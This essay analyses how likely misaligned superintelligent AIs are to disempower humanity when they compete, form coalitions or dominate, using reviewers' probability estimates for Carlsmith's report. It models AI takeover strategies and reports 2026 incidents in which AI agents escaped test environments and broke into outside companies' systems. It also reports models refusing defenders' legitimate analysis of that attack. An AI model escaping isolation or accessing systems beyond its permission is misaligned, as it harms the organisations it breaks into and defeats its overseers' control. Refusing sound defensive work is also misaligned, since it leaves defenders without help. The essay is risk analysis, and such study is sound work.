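The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that humanity would probably be safer with many superintelligent AIs than with one. In a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, they suppose that each new superintelligence has a 10% chance of being aligned. If one defeats all the others, humanity's chance of a good outcome is about 10%. If a large population survives, about a tenth will be aligned and can act as humanity's advocates. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think humanity could survive even if most of the AIs are misaligned, as long as the aligned ones form a critical mass.

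How much this helps depends on the size of the critical mass. Suppose there are ten superintelligences, each with an independent 10% chance of being aligned. The chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, but the chance that several are aligned is much lower.

| What it takes to protect humans | Probability |
|---|---|
| One AI rules, and it is aligned | 10% |
| At least one of ten AIs is aligned | 65% |
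| At least two of ten are aligned | 26% |
| At least three of ten are aligned | 7% |

Ten AIs are therefore safer than one only if one or two aligned AIs can protect humans from the other eight or nine. The advantage also disappears if all ten share any flaw, so that they are either all aligned or all misaligned. The probability is then 10% in every row.

With more AIs, the result depends even more on the size of the critical mass. Among a hundred independent AIs, the chance that at least five are aligned is about 98%, but the chance that at least twenty are is only 0.2%. A large population makes it nearly certain that roughly a tenth of the AIs are aligned, so humanity's fate depends on whether a tenth is enough.

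The balance of power between aligned and misaligned AIs may also matter more than how many there are of each. Ben Levinstein, another reviewer of Carlsmith's report, wanted more attention paid to this balance. A single aligned AI that designs most of the world's chips could matter more than nine misaligned ones that write advertisements. A high alignment tax would tend to make the aligned AIs weaker, so if a tenth of AIs were aligned, they might hold much less than a tenth of the power. But Levinstein also thought humans might have advantages that don't depend on intelligence, such as starting out owning nearly everything.

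Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that if superintelligences fight long wars that none of them can win, humanity could become a "civilian casualty" even if many of the AIs are on its side. They still tentatively prefer many AIs to one, but accept that this preference could reverse if lasting conflict is likely enough.

### Would there be any rivals?

Their argument for having many AIs helps only if the first superintelligence doesn't eliminate its competitors. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this as a race. The first AI needs some time to prepare an attack on the others. The second AI starts later and needs some time to prepare its defense. A single AI wins if

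attack time < lag time + defense time

where the lag is how far the second AI is behind the first. Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare, the lag is 15 days and a defense takes three days. The second AI is ready on day 18, well before the attack, so both survive. If the lag is 60 days and an attack takes only six, the first AI has won before the second is able to do anything.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally that the attacker will have the advantage. In cybersecurity, an attacker needs only one unfixed weakness, while the defender has to find most or all weaknesses. They note that very large investments in defense could reverse this. But if they are right about the attacker's advantage, the outcome they consider safer is the less likely one.

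Carlsmith likewise told Aschenbrenner that he finds it plausible that one AI will dominate, because AI could turn a modest lead into an overwhelming one. He admitted that anyone who expects this has to explain why no government or company has already taken over the world. His suggested explanations include more powerful future technology and faster change.

### A battle royale

Another argument for hope assumes that the AIs are mortal enemies. An AI whose goal is to turn the universe into paperclips can't share it with one whose goal is to turn it into pencils, or even with its own next version if a software update has changed the goal from red paperclips to blue ones. On this view, any alliance among AIs is likely to collapse, because each member expects the others to attack eventually and gains by attacking first.

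Each AI then has to decide how long to wait. Its chance of defeating humanity grows as it learns and gathers resources, but so does the number of rivals it would have to defeat afterward. If all the AIs are equally likely to win the final war, an AI's chance of overall victory is

chance of defeating humanity ÷ number of AIs

Suppose an AI's chance of defeating humanity starts at 1% and doubles every year. If the number of AIs grows by half each year, the AI should wait, because its chance of overall victory rises by a third each year. If the number of AIs triples each year, that chance falls by a third each year, so the AI should attack at once, even though it will almost certainly fail.

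In the second case, people would see a long series of failed attacks and have time to prepare. AIs might also report one another to gain people's trust. And if one AI came close to winning, all the others would have a reason to help humans stop it.

The argument depends heavily on the AIs being greedy. AIs that would be content with a tenth of the world have much less reason to rush or to betray one another. AIs that help humans stop the leading AI do so to protect themselves, so they may not help against a rival that takes only from humans.

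### Rivals can still conquer

Conquerors can fight one another and still take power from the people they conquer, as the Spanish did in the Inca Empire. Francisco Pizarro and Diego de Almagro began the conquest as partners, then went to war over the city of Cusco. Pizarro's side executed Almagro in 1538, and Almagro's supporters murdered Pizarro three years later. The Spanish still kept most of the empire. An Inca state survived in the mountains at Vilcabamba until Spain conquered it in 1572.

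The feud between the Spanish factions would have helped the Inca much more if the Inca had been strong enough to take back what the factions were fighting over. The example doesn't show how often such feuds save the weaker party. It also differs from the AI case because the Spanish could call on reinforcements from outside the empire, which AIs presumably couldn't.

### Competing for what people produce

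Competition might also lead rival AIs to treat people well enough to keep them from leaving. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) models this with several superintelligent AIs that each control an area and are too strong for any government to punish. The AIs care nothing for human welfare, but they want something that people produce, such as zinc. Each AI can seize all the zinc in its area or *skim*, taking only some of it. If an AI takes everything, people permanently move part of their production to a rival's area.

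Suppose an AI can either seize a zinc supply or skim from it every year. Seizing it yields zinc worth 100 in the first year but only 10 in each later year, because people move production away. Skimming yields 40 every year. The better choice depends on how patient the AI is. Economists measure patience with a discount factor, which is the value today of receiving 1 next year.

| Discount factor | Total value of seizing everything | Total value of skimming |
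|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (patient) | 190 | 400 |
| 0.5 (impatient) | 110 | 80 |

With these numbers, the AI skims if its discount factor is at least two-thirds. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. He therefore warns that training AIs to care only about the short term, which some researchers have proposed as a safety measure, could backfire if the AIs became powerful anyway.

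Competition no longer protects people if they can't leave, if the AIs collude, or if one AI becomes far stronger than its rivals. Even then, Thompson argues, a patient AI would behave like a sensible autocrat and tax people instead of ruining them, since ruined people produce less. In his model, the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish or escape the AI and it cares only about the short term.

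However, people in these scenarios avoid ruin but don't keep power. An AI that takes 40% of everything they make, and could take the rest whenever it liked, has already disempowered them. The aggregation step could therefore be true in most of Thompson's scenarios. The main exception is the one in which governments can still punish the AI. His argument is a better reason to lower the probability of Carlsmith's sixth premise, that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, than to lower that of the fifth.

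The AIs must also want what people produce. Thompson expects this for a standard economic reason, which is that even an AI better than people at everything gains by leaving simple work to them and spending its time on harder problems. But people might still not earn enough to live on. Horses could still pull plows after the tractor arrived, but farmers kept far fewer of them, partly because the land that fed the horses had more profitable uses. AIs might likewise decide that farmland is more useful to them for solar panels.

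### Would power-sharing last?

Humans would do better if they kept a real share of power, and rivalry among AIs might let them do so even as the weakest party. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that small states often gain influence by joining coalitions. Suppose two AIs each hold 45% of power, humans hold 10%, and any side with more than half can get its way. Each AI needs an ally to win, and humans' 10% would be enough, so both have a reason to offer humans good terms.

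Humans can lose that influence quickly. If one AI grows until it holds 52%, with 41% for its rival and 7% for humans, it no longer needs an ally. Humans also lose their influence if the two AIs ally with each other. The human share doesn't have to fall very far first in either case.

The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, Confederacy was in a similar position in the first half of the eighteenth century. It stayed largely neutral between Britain and France, and both gave it gifts and trading privileges to keep it friendly. After Britain defeated France in North America, the British commander cut back the gifts.

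Laws might make such arrangements last longer. They let people with conflicting aims trade and own things without constant fighting, and misaligned AIs might want similar rules for the same reason. But rules that rivals write for their own protection don't necessarily protect anyone else, just as property law settles disputes between farmers but does very little for their chickens. Carlsmith told Aschenbrenner that intelligent agents might well converge on some kinds of cooperation, but probably not as much as the weaker ones would like.

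An agreement is also hard to keep if one party's power is growing. An AI that accepts half of the world's computing power today may be able to take all of it in five years, and its promise not to do so gives people little assurance if nobody can enforce it. It would therefore help people to ask for benefits that are hard to take back. A short-lived bargain could lead to case A if AIs that still need people's permission or protection help people learn to build and verify aligned AIs, though people would still have to check that the help was honest.

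If humans permanently kept even 10% of power, the aggregation step would be false. Most people would consider that a bad outcome, but humans would still have some influence over the future.

### What happened when agents escaped in 2026

The incidents of summer 2026 are a modest test of how well people detect and stop AIs that get out of control. 凤凰网's *OpenAI：我们黑了不止一家公司，Anthropic：我也是* (2026), a Chinese news report, covers OpenAI's disclosure that its agents got out of their test environment and broke into both Hugging Face and a customer's account at Modal Labs, a cloud company. It also covers Anthropic's subsequent check of its own tests. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organizations after isolation failed.

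The agents did not end up in control of anything important, and people investigated what they did. This supports Aschenbrenner's expectation that the rest of the world can stop an AI that misbehaves. But the companies running the agents were slow to notice. The programmer Simon Willison recounts that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing which AI was behind it, and that OpenAI identified its own models five days later. A former US government hacker quoted by 凤凰网 called both companies negligent because neither had caught any of its break-ins immediately.

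Competition among AI developers did help the defenders. When Hugging Face's security team asked leading American models to examine the attack, the models refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish people investigating an attack from people planning one. The team instead ran GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, on its own machines to analyze more than 17,000 log entries. In Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender". Wider access would presumably help some attackers too.

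This is a small example of case B. The defenders needed a capable tool they could run themselves, and didn't need to settle whether it would be safe with real power. The refusals also resemble an alignment tax, since safeguards meant to prevent harm made the American models less useful for defense. But GLM helped people understand the attack afterward, which is much easier than stopping another AI during an attack.

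The test was also easy because OpenAI's agents were pursuing a good score rather than power. An AI trying to stay free would have had more reason to hide, spread and resist removal. The successful response is therefore encouraging about accidents of this size, but it provides little evidence about whether people could contain many AIs trying to keep what they took.

Governments responded much more slowly. The European Union's AI Office found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and demanded more information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). News of those requests came in October, and legal experts disagreed about whether the EU's AI Act covered the incidents. In early December, the European Commission was still assessing the replies. Formal investigations could begin that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly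 sales, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

That is about five months after the break-in at Hugging Face. If the length of tasks AIs can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as Faisal reported, it grows about 2.6-fold in five months. When regulators take that long to open an investigation, the models that caused the incident are already well behind the best ones.

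In the United States, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, citing the Hugging Face incident. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models on the government's orders. Developers would also have to report certain serious events, including a model hiding its actions from monitors, but only if they happened outside structured testing. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had all escaped from tests, so the companies might not have had to report what happened.

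## How do the probability estimates change when AIs do not cooperate?

Open Philanthropy asked outside readers to review Carlsmith's report and give their own probability for each premise. Eleven gave a separate number for the aggregation step, ranging from far below 1% to 95%. Their median was 50%, compared with Carlsmith's 40%. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same questions to 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions. Their median was 5%.

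The questionnaire asked for one estimate for the whole premise, so respondents didn't have to say how much of their estimate depended on AIs working together. To estimate the risk without cooperation, we need to work out how much the total risk depends on this premise and then divide the premise into cases.

### What each estimate does to the total

Carlsmith's other five credences multiply to about 0.128. Multiplying this by the probability of the aggregation step gives the total, so every ten percentage points on that step add about 1.3 points to the total. The table replaces Carlsmith's credence for this step with each reviewer's and keeps his other five. The last column gives the reviewer's own estimate of the total risk by 2070.

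| Reviewer | Aggregation step | Carlsmith's total with this number | Reviewer's own total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI forecaster | 95% | 12.2% | 65% |
| Anonymous engineer on an AI research team | 90% | 11.6% | 2% |
| Eli Lifland, forecaster | 80% | 10.3% | 30% |
| David Wallace, philosopher of physics | 75% | 9.6% | 2% |
| Neel Nanda, AI safety researcher | 64% | 8.2% | 9% |
| Ben Levinstein, philosopher | 50% | 6.4% | 12% |
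| Christian Tarsney, philosopher | 50% | 6.4% | 3.5% |
| Carlsmith (2021) | 40% | 5.1% | 5% |
| Ben Garfinkel, AI governance researcher | 30% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 20% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| Superforecasters (median, May 2023) | 5% | 0.6% | 1% |
| Thorstad | 0.5% | 0.06% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous academic computer scientist | Far below 1% | Far below 0.1% | Below 0.001% |

Changing the estimate for this one premise can move Carlsmith's total from almost nothing to 12%. But the figures in the last two columns often differ widely. Kokotajlo and the engineer give nearly the same estimate for the aggregation step, yet Kokotajlo's own total is more than thirty times the engineer's.

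### Why borrowing one number is rough

The reviewers all answered the question assuming the first four premises had come true, but they imagined different worlds. The engineer gave the fourth premise only 10%, expecting warning shots and feedback to prevent a trillion-dollar disaster. If the disaster happened anyway, those protections must have failed, which may be why the engineer was then so pessimistic. Carlsmith gave the fourth premise 65%, so the same disaster would surprise him much less. Putting the engineer's 90% after Carlsmith's 65% therefore combines Carlsmith's estimate of how likely the disaster is with the engineer's view of what it would imply.

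Reviewers also drew the line between the last two premises in different places. Aschenbrenner's 20% for the fifth premise mostly leaves out milder disempowerment. He gave the sixth premise 50% and noted that he would have gone lower if he had counted the milder cases. His two estimates should therefore be used together. Their product is 10%, compared with 38% for Carlsmith. Replacing both of Carlsmith's estimates with Aschenbrenner's lowers Carlsmith's total to about 1.4%, while replacing only the fifth lowers it to 2.6%.

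Garfinkel wasn't sure which outcomes counted. He asked about the world in Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, where computer emulations of human brains do nearly all the work. Carlsmith replied that he tends to think of emulated humans as human. If they didn't count as human, and had gained power through trades that people agreed to but wouldn't have wanted on reflection, he would call it an edge case. Readers who expect the same future could give very different probabilities depending on whether they include such cases.

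Some of the low totals also depend on timing. Wallace gave a 10% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, Aschenbrenner 25% and Garfinkel 30%. If we set that premise to 100% and keep their other answers, Aschenbrenner's total rises from 0.5% to about 2% and Garfinkel's from 0.4% to about 1.4%. Wallace gave no number for the sixth premise, but his estimates for the first five would then multiply to 17%.

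But their other answers might change. Aschenbrenner wrote that his longer timelines for APS systems were an important part of his optimism about alignment, because people would have more experience and better tools when the truly dangerous systems arrived. If those systems come early, he also loses part of his reason for halving Carlsmith's number.

### Where the superforecasters differ from Carlsmith

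The superforecasters' medians for the six premises, in order, were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. Multiplying the first four gives about a 10% chance that misaligned AIs cause a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, not far below Carlsmith's 14%. Including the fifth premise, the aggregation step, lowers their figure to about 0.5% and his to 5.4%. The superforecasters roughly agree with Carlsmith on how likely the disaster is, but disagree with him about whether people could recover from it.

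With the sixth premise included, the superforecasters' medians multiply to about 0.2%. But when they estimated the total directly, the median was 1%, five times as high. Part of the gap may arise because multiplying medians can give a different result from taking the median of each forecaster's product. Suppose one forecaster gives two premises probabilities of 80% and 20%, a second gives them 20% and 80%, and a third gives both 20%. The median for each premise is 20%, and the product of those medians is 4%. But the forecasters' own products are 16%, 16% and 4%, with a median of 16%. Answering one premise at a time may also have led the superforecasters to a lower figure than they believed.

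Carlsmith moved only slightly toward them. Their written arguments did little to change his mind, and he was unsure how much to trust their record on questions about the distant future. He also regarded the sixth premise as largely a question of ethics, where skill at forecasting helps less. That last reason doesn't apply to the 5%, which is a forecast about who ends up with power.

### Which estimates depend on how AIs treat one another

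Aschenbrenner's estimate depends most clearly on whether AIs cooperate, because he thought that disaster required either a sudden leap by one AI or a long deception by many. If he became certain that AIs would never cooperate, he would have reason to lower his estimate below 20%.

Levinstein stressed the balance of power between aligned and misaligned AIs, and also wanted more attention to the chance that people would hand over power voluntarily. The engineer thought Carlsmith's comparison with climate change was misleading, because far more people and companies can emit carbon than will be able to build an APS system. Having fewer developers also limits how many different kinds of misaligned AI there could be.

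Garfinkel was more optimistic about dangers that emerge when many systems interact than about dangers from individual systems that seek power. For example, an automated company might consist of hundreds of narrow AIs, none of which has plans of its own. Keeping people involved at the right points could then help a lot. Carlsmith agreed. This is a reason for optimism about that kind of multi-AI future, but not about one in which many separate AIs each seek power.

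Other reviewers based their estimates on different considerations. Kokotajlo expected suitable warning shots to be easy to miss and humanity's response to be poor. Nanda wanted a separate premise for warning shots, and Thorstad doubted that disempowerment would be permanent. Learning that AIs don't cooperate wouldn't obviously change any of these views much.

The table omits Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, because his *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* addresses the short version of the argument, which has three premises. He gave them probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. Much of his thinking concerns a decisive strategic advantage, and his example is an AI "capable of wiping out the entirety of humanity in an afternoon". Such an AI needs no allies, so a proof that AIs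 can't cooperate would do little to reassure him.

### Dividing the 40% by case

We can separate the cases by asking what form the misaligned AIs take if the first four premises are true, and how likely humans are to lose power in each case. The figures in the next table are illustrative, and their only connection to Carlsmith is that they add up to roughly his 40%.

| Case | Chance of this case | Chance that humans are disempowered in it | Contribution |
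|---|---|---|---|
| One AI dominates | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| A coalition of AIs acts together | 25% | 60% | 15% |
| Many AIs seek power without coordinating | 55% | 16% | 8.8% |
| All cases | 100% | | 39.8% |

The uncoordinated case is the most common here but adds the least to the total risk, because humans usually keep their power in it. The chance that they lose it is only 16%, which reflects the hope that rival AIs will expose one another, bargain with people or leave openings for correction. The chance is 80% with a dominant AI because, by definition, it has already become more powerful than its rivals, though people might still catch it before it acts.

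Now suppose we learn that no coalition will form. The 25% for that case drops out, and the other two cases have to be scaled up so that their chances again add to 100%:

(16% + 8.8%) ÷ 0.75 ≈ 33%

If AIs do not cooperate, Carlsmith's total falls from 5.1% to 4.2%. If we also rule out a dominant AI, only the uncoordinated case remains, and the estimate is 16% for the aggregation step and 2.1% for the total.

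| What we assume | Aggregation step | Total | Total if the first two premises are certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three cases are possible | 40% | 5.1% | 10% |
| No coalition | 33% | 4.2% | 8% |
| No coalition and no dominant AI | 16% | 2.1% | 4% |

The last column updates the calculation for people who think that APS systems are now feasible and that companies plainly want to build them. On that view, the risk from purely uncoordinated AIs is about 4%, close to the 5% Carlsmith originally gave for all cases combined.

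With these figures, ruling out cooperation lowers the total by less than a fifth. Most of the fall from 5.1% to 2.1% comes from ruling out the dominant AI. So someone who argues that there's little to worry about because the AIs won't cooperate also needs to explain why no single AI will get far ahead.

There is a catch in the 33%. It applies if we *discover* that the world isn't one where AIs form coalitions. If we instead *prevent* a coalition, for example by blocking every channel between the AIs, its would-be members are still misaligned and still want power. They join the uncoordinated case, which then has a chance of 80%:

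0.20 × 80% + 0.80 × 16% ≈ 29%

The total is then 3.7%. Preventing coalitions helps more than discovering that there won't be any, because it makes the most dangerous worlds with many AIs safer instead of only showing that we don't live in one. But it doesn't remove the full 15 percentage points that coalitions contributed, since some of those worlds would go badly even without coalitions.

### How much depends on the 16%

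The figure for uncoordinated AIs matters more than any other in the split and is also the hardest to defend. Below, we vary it and keep everything else the same.

| Chance that uncoordinated AIs disempower humans | Aggregation step, all three cases | Total, uncoordinated case only | Same total if the first two premises are certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 16% | 40% | 2.1% | 4% |
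| 30% | 48% | 3.9% | 7% |
| 50% | 59% | 6.4% | 12% |

The risk from uncoordinated AIs grows tenfold from the first row to the last. At 40%, uncoordinated AIs would be as dangerous as Carlsmith's original mixture, so assuming that AIs neither cooperate nor dominate wouldn't lower his total.

The 16% is what remains after we fix the total at 40% and choose figures for the other two cases. Suppose dominant AIs and coalitions are less likely, with a chance of 10% each. They then contribute 8% and 6%, which leaves 26% for the uncoordinated case, now with a chance of 80%. Humans must lose in about 33% of those worlds, twice as often as before. The total from uncoordinated AIs alone becomes 4.2%. Someone who accepts Carlsmith's 40% and doubts that AIs will cooperate should therefore be more worried about uncoordinated AIs, unless they expect a single AI to dominate.

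Garfinkel asked Carlsmith whether people could lose power piecemeal, with one set of AIs removing a "unit" of human agency this year and another set removing another the next. Carlsmith thought this could happen, but he was more hopeful that people would notice and stop it if it happened slowly. He said he put the most weight on two scenarios. In one, some subset of AIs gains nearly all the power through something like a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). In the other, misaligned systems all over the world gain power in different ways within a fairly short period, perhaps under five years, "not through some coordinated rebellion or particular disaster".

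Carlsmith gave no numbers for the two scenarios. But if each accounts for about half of his 40%, uncoordinated AIs contribute 20 percentage points instead of 8.8. With a 55% chance of the uncoordinated case, humans would lose in about 36% of those worlds, and the total from uncoordinated AIs alone would be 4.7%. The illustrative split may therefore make these AIs look much safer than he thinks they are.

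His answer also suggests that the 16% should depend on speed, because correction takes time whether or not the AIs are talking to each other. Suppose that a quarter of uncoordinated worlds move fast, in Carlsmith's sense of under five years, and that humans lose in 40% of the fast worlds and 8% of the slow ones. The average is 0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 8% = 16%. If three-quarters of the worlds move fast, the average doubles to 32%.

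The estimate also depends heavily on how far the AIs' flaws have a common cause. A figure near 5% is more plausible if their failures are mostly independent.

### Does multiplying many steps make the answer too low?

Kokotajlo and Soares both worried about what critics call the multiple-stage fallacy, the tendency to reach a low probability by splitting a claim into many steps. A reader commenting on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* thought 5% was far too low and suspected that this was the main disagreement over method.

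In the simplest case, someone who is reluctant to sound confident gives every uncertain premise 50%. The overall probability is then 12.5% with three premises and 1.6% with six, although the person knows nothing more in the second case. Soares preferred Carlsmith's three-premise version partly for this reason.

Dividing the aggregation step into more sub-claims makes it more vulnerable to the same error. When we broke the uncoordinated route into four sub-claims and gave each 80%, the product was 41%. With 90% for each, it would have been 66%, and few people can tell whether they are 80% or 90% confident. Dividing the step by *case* can cause the opposite error, because we add the cases' contributions. Someone who gives every route to disaster at least 5% can push the total up by listing more routes.

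People may also fail to take the earlier premises seriously enough when they judge the later ones. Soares pointed out that the future usually surprises us. If it follows the first two stages of a story that someone told in advance, that person probably understood something about how events would unfold, and the later stages deserve more confidence than they did at the start. A reader who only vaguely imagines the trillion-dollar disaster may give the aggregation step a probability that fits today's calmer world.

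Kokotajlo's probabilities for the six premises multiply to about 44%, but his own total was 65%. Some of the 21-point difference could come from catastrophes that don't fit the premises. If those don't explain all of it, then even someone on guard against the problem gets a lower number from multiplying the probabilities than from thinking about the conclusion directly.

Carlsmith had listed these dangers before his reviewers raised them. He answered that an argument with very few premises can hide how many things have to go wrong. As a check, he rewrote the argument in hopeful terms, with a probability that each premise was false, and arrived at the same total. This is a weak check, because he deliberately kept the two sets of numbers consistent and was used to thinking in the original six premises.

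In his replies to Soares, he argued that the right number of steps depends on the claim. If someone predicts that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery, anyone judging that prediction *should* break it into parts and multiply their probabilities. For AI, he thought at least two parts were unavoidable, that AI arrives and that people then fail to survive it, and three seemed close to the minimum. If something makes several premises likely to be true together, he would state it as a separate premise. His candidates included a fast takeoff and a civilization that is generally incompetent at responding to problems.

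Incompetence is the possible source of correlation between premises that matters most for uncoordinated AIs. A government that ignores the first warning is likely to ignore the tenth, so the failures that would make the fourth premise true also make failure at the fifth more likely. But Carlsmith saw no such link between how hard alignment is and when powerful AI arrives, so he didn't think the correlation from incompetence justified raising the probability of every premise.

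### Starting from survival instead of disaster

Soares objected more fundamentally to Carlsmith's choice to break disaster, rather than survival, into steps. He argued that many different failures lead to disaster, while survival requires several things to go right. He therefore thought people should also break survival into steps and see whether the two answers agree.

AIs often won't cooperate. Suppose survival requires three things, and a cautious person gives each a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones happen. The estimated chance of survival is then 12.5%, and the chance of disaster is 87.5%. If the same person had instead started from three steps required for disaster and given each 50%, the estimated chance of disaster would have been 12.5%. The person was equally cautious both times, so the difference comes from the framing.

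Carlsmith found this approach helpful but questioned whether survival requires everything on such a list. Humanity might survive even if AI came early, for instance, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the alignment problem. In the example, if people have a 30% chance of surviving when at least one of the three is missing, the overall chance of survival rises from 12.5% to about 39%.

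Lifland made a related objection that applies more directly to the aggregation step. He thought the premises encouraged readers to imagine a particular AI or set of AIs and ask how likely it was to disempower humanity. But people are safe only if they reach a state in which *nobody* deploys an AI that could do this. He compared such states to winning positions in a board game, which players aim for long before the game ends. With many developers, a safe state may be so hard to reach that readers should give a premise a very high probability, but they hesitate to because it feels overconfident.

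Suppose that after the trillion-dollar disaster there is a 5% chance each year that some developer releases AIs whose power-seeking people can't reverse. Over forty years, the chance of at least one such release is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. If new safeguards instead halve the yearly risk every year, the forty-year chance is about 10%. The difference comes from whether people reach a lasting safe state, which is easy to overlook when judging one AI at a time.

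Carlsmith replied that a forecast of reaching a near-ideal future would have to cover too much, including misuse of aligned AI and dangers unrelated to AI. But he agreed that it matters whether the world reaches a state where no one deploys AIs that disempower humanity, and that his report could have emphasized this more. Lifland accepted that the other dangers were outside the project, but still thought it important to work out which states would be stable enough to prevent a catastrophe.

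His objection affects the uncoordinated case most. People can picture and judge a dominant AI or a coalition as a single thing. Uncoordinated AIs come from many developers over many years, so a reader who pictures them one at a time will tend to underestimate the probability. The 16% estimate implies an 84% chance that people, having just suffered a trillion-dollar disaster, will keep every later group of misaligned AIs from permanently taking power by 2070. A reader who finds 16% reasonable but 84% too optimistic has not yet settled on an estimate.
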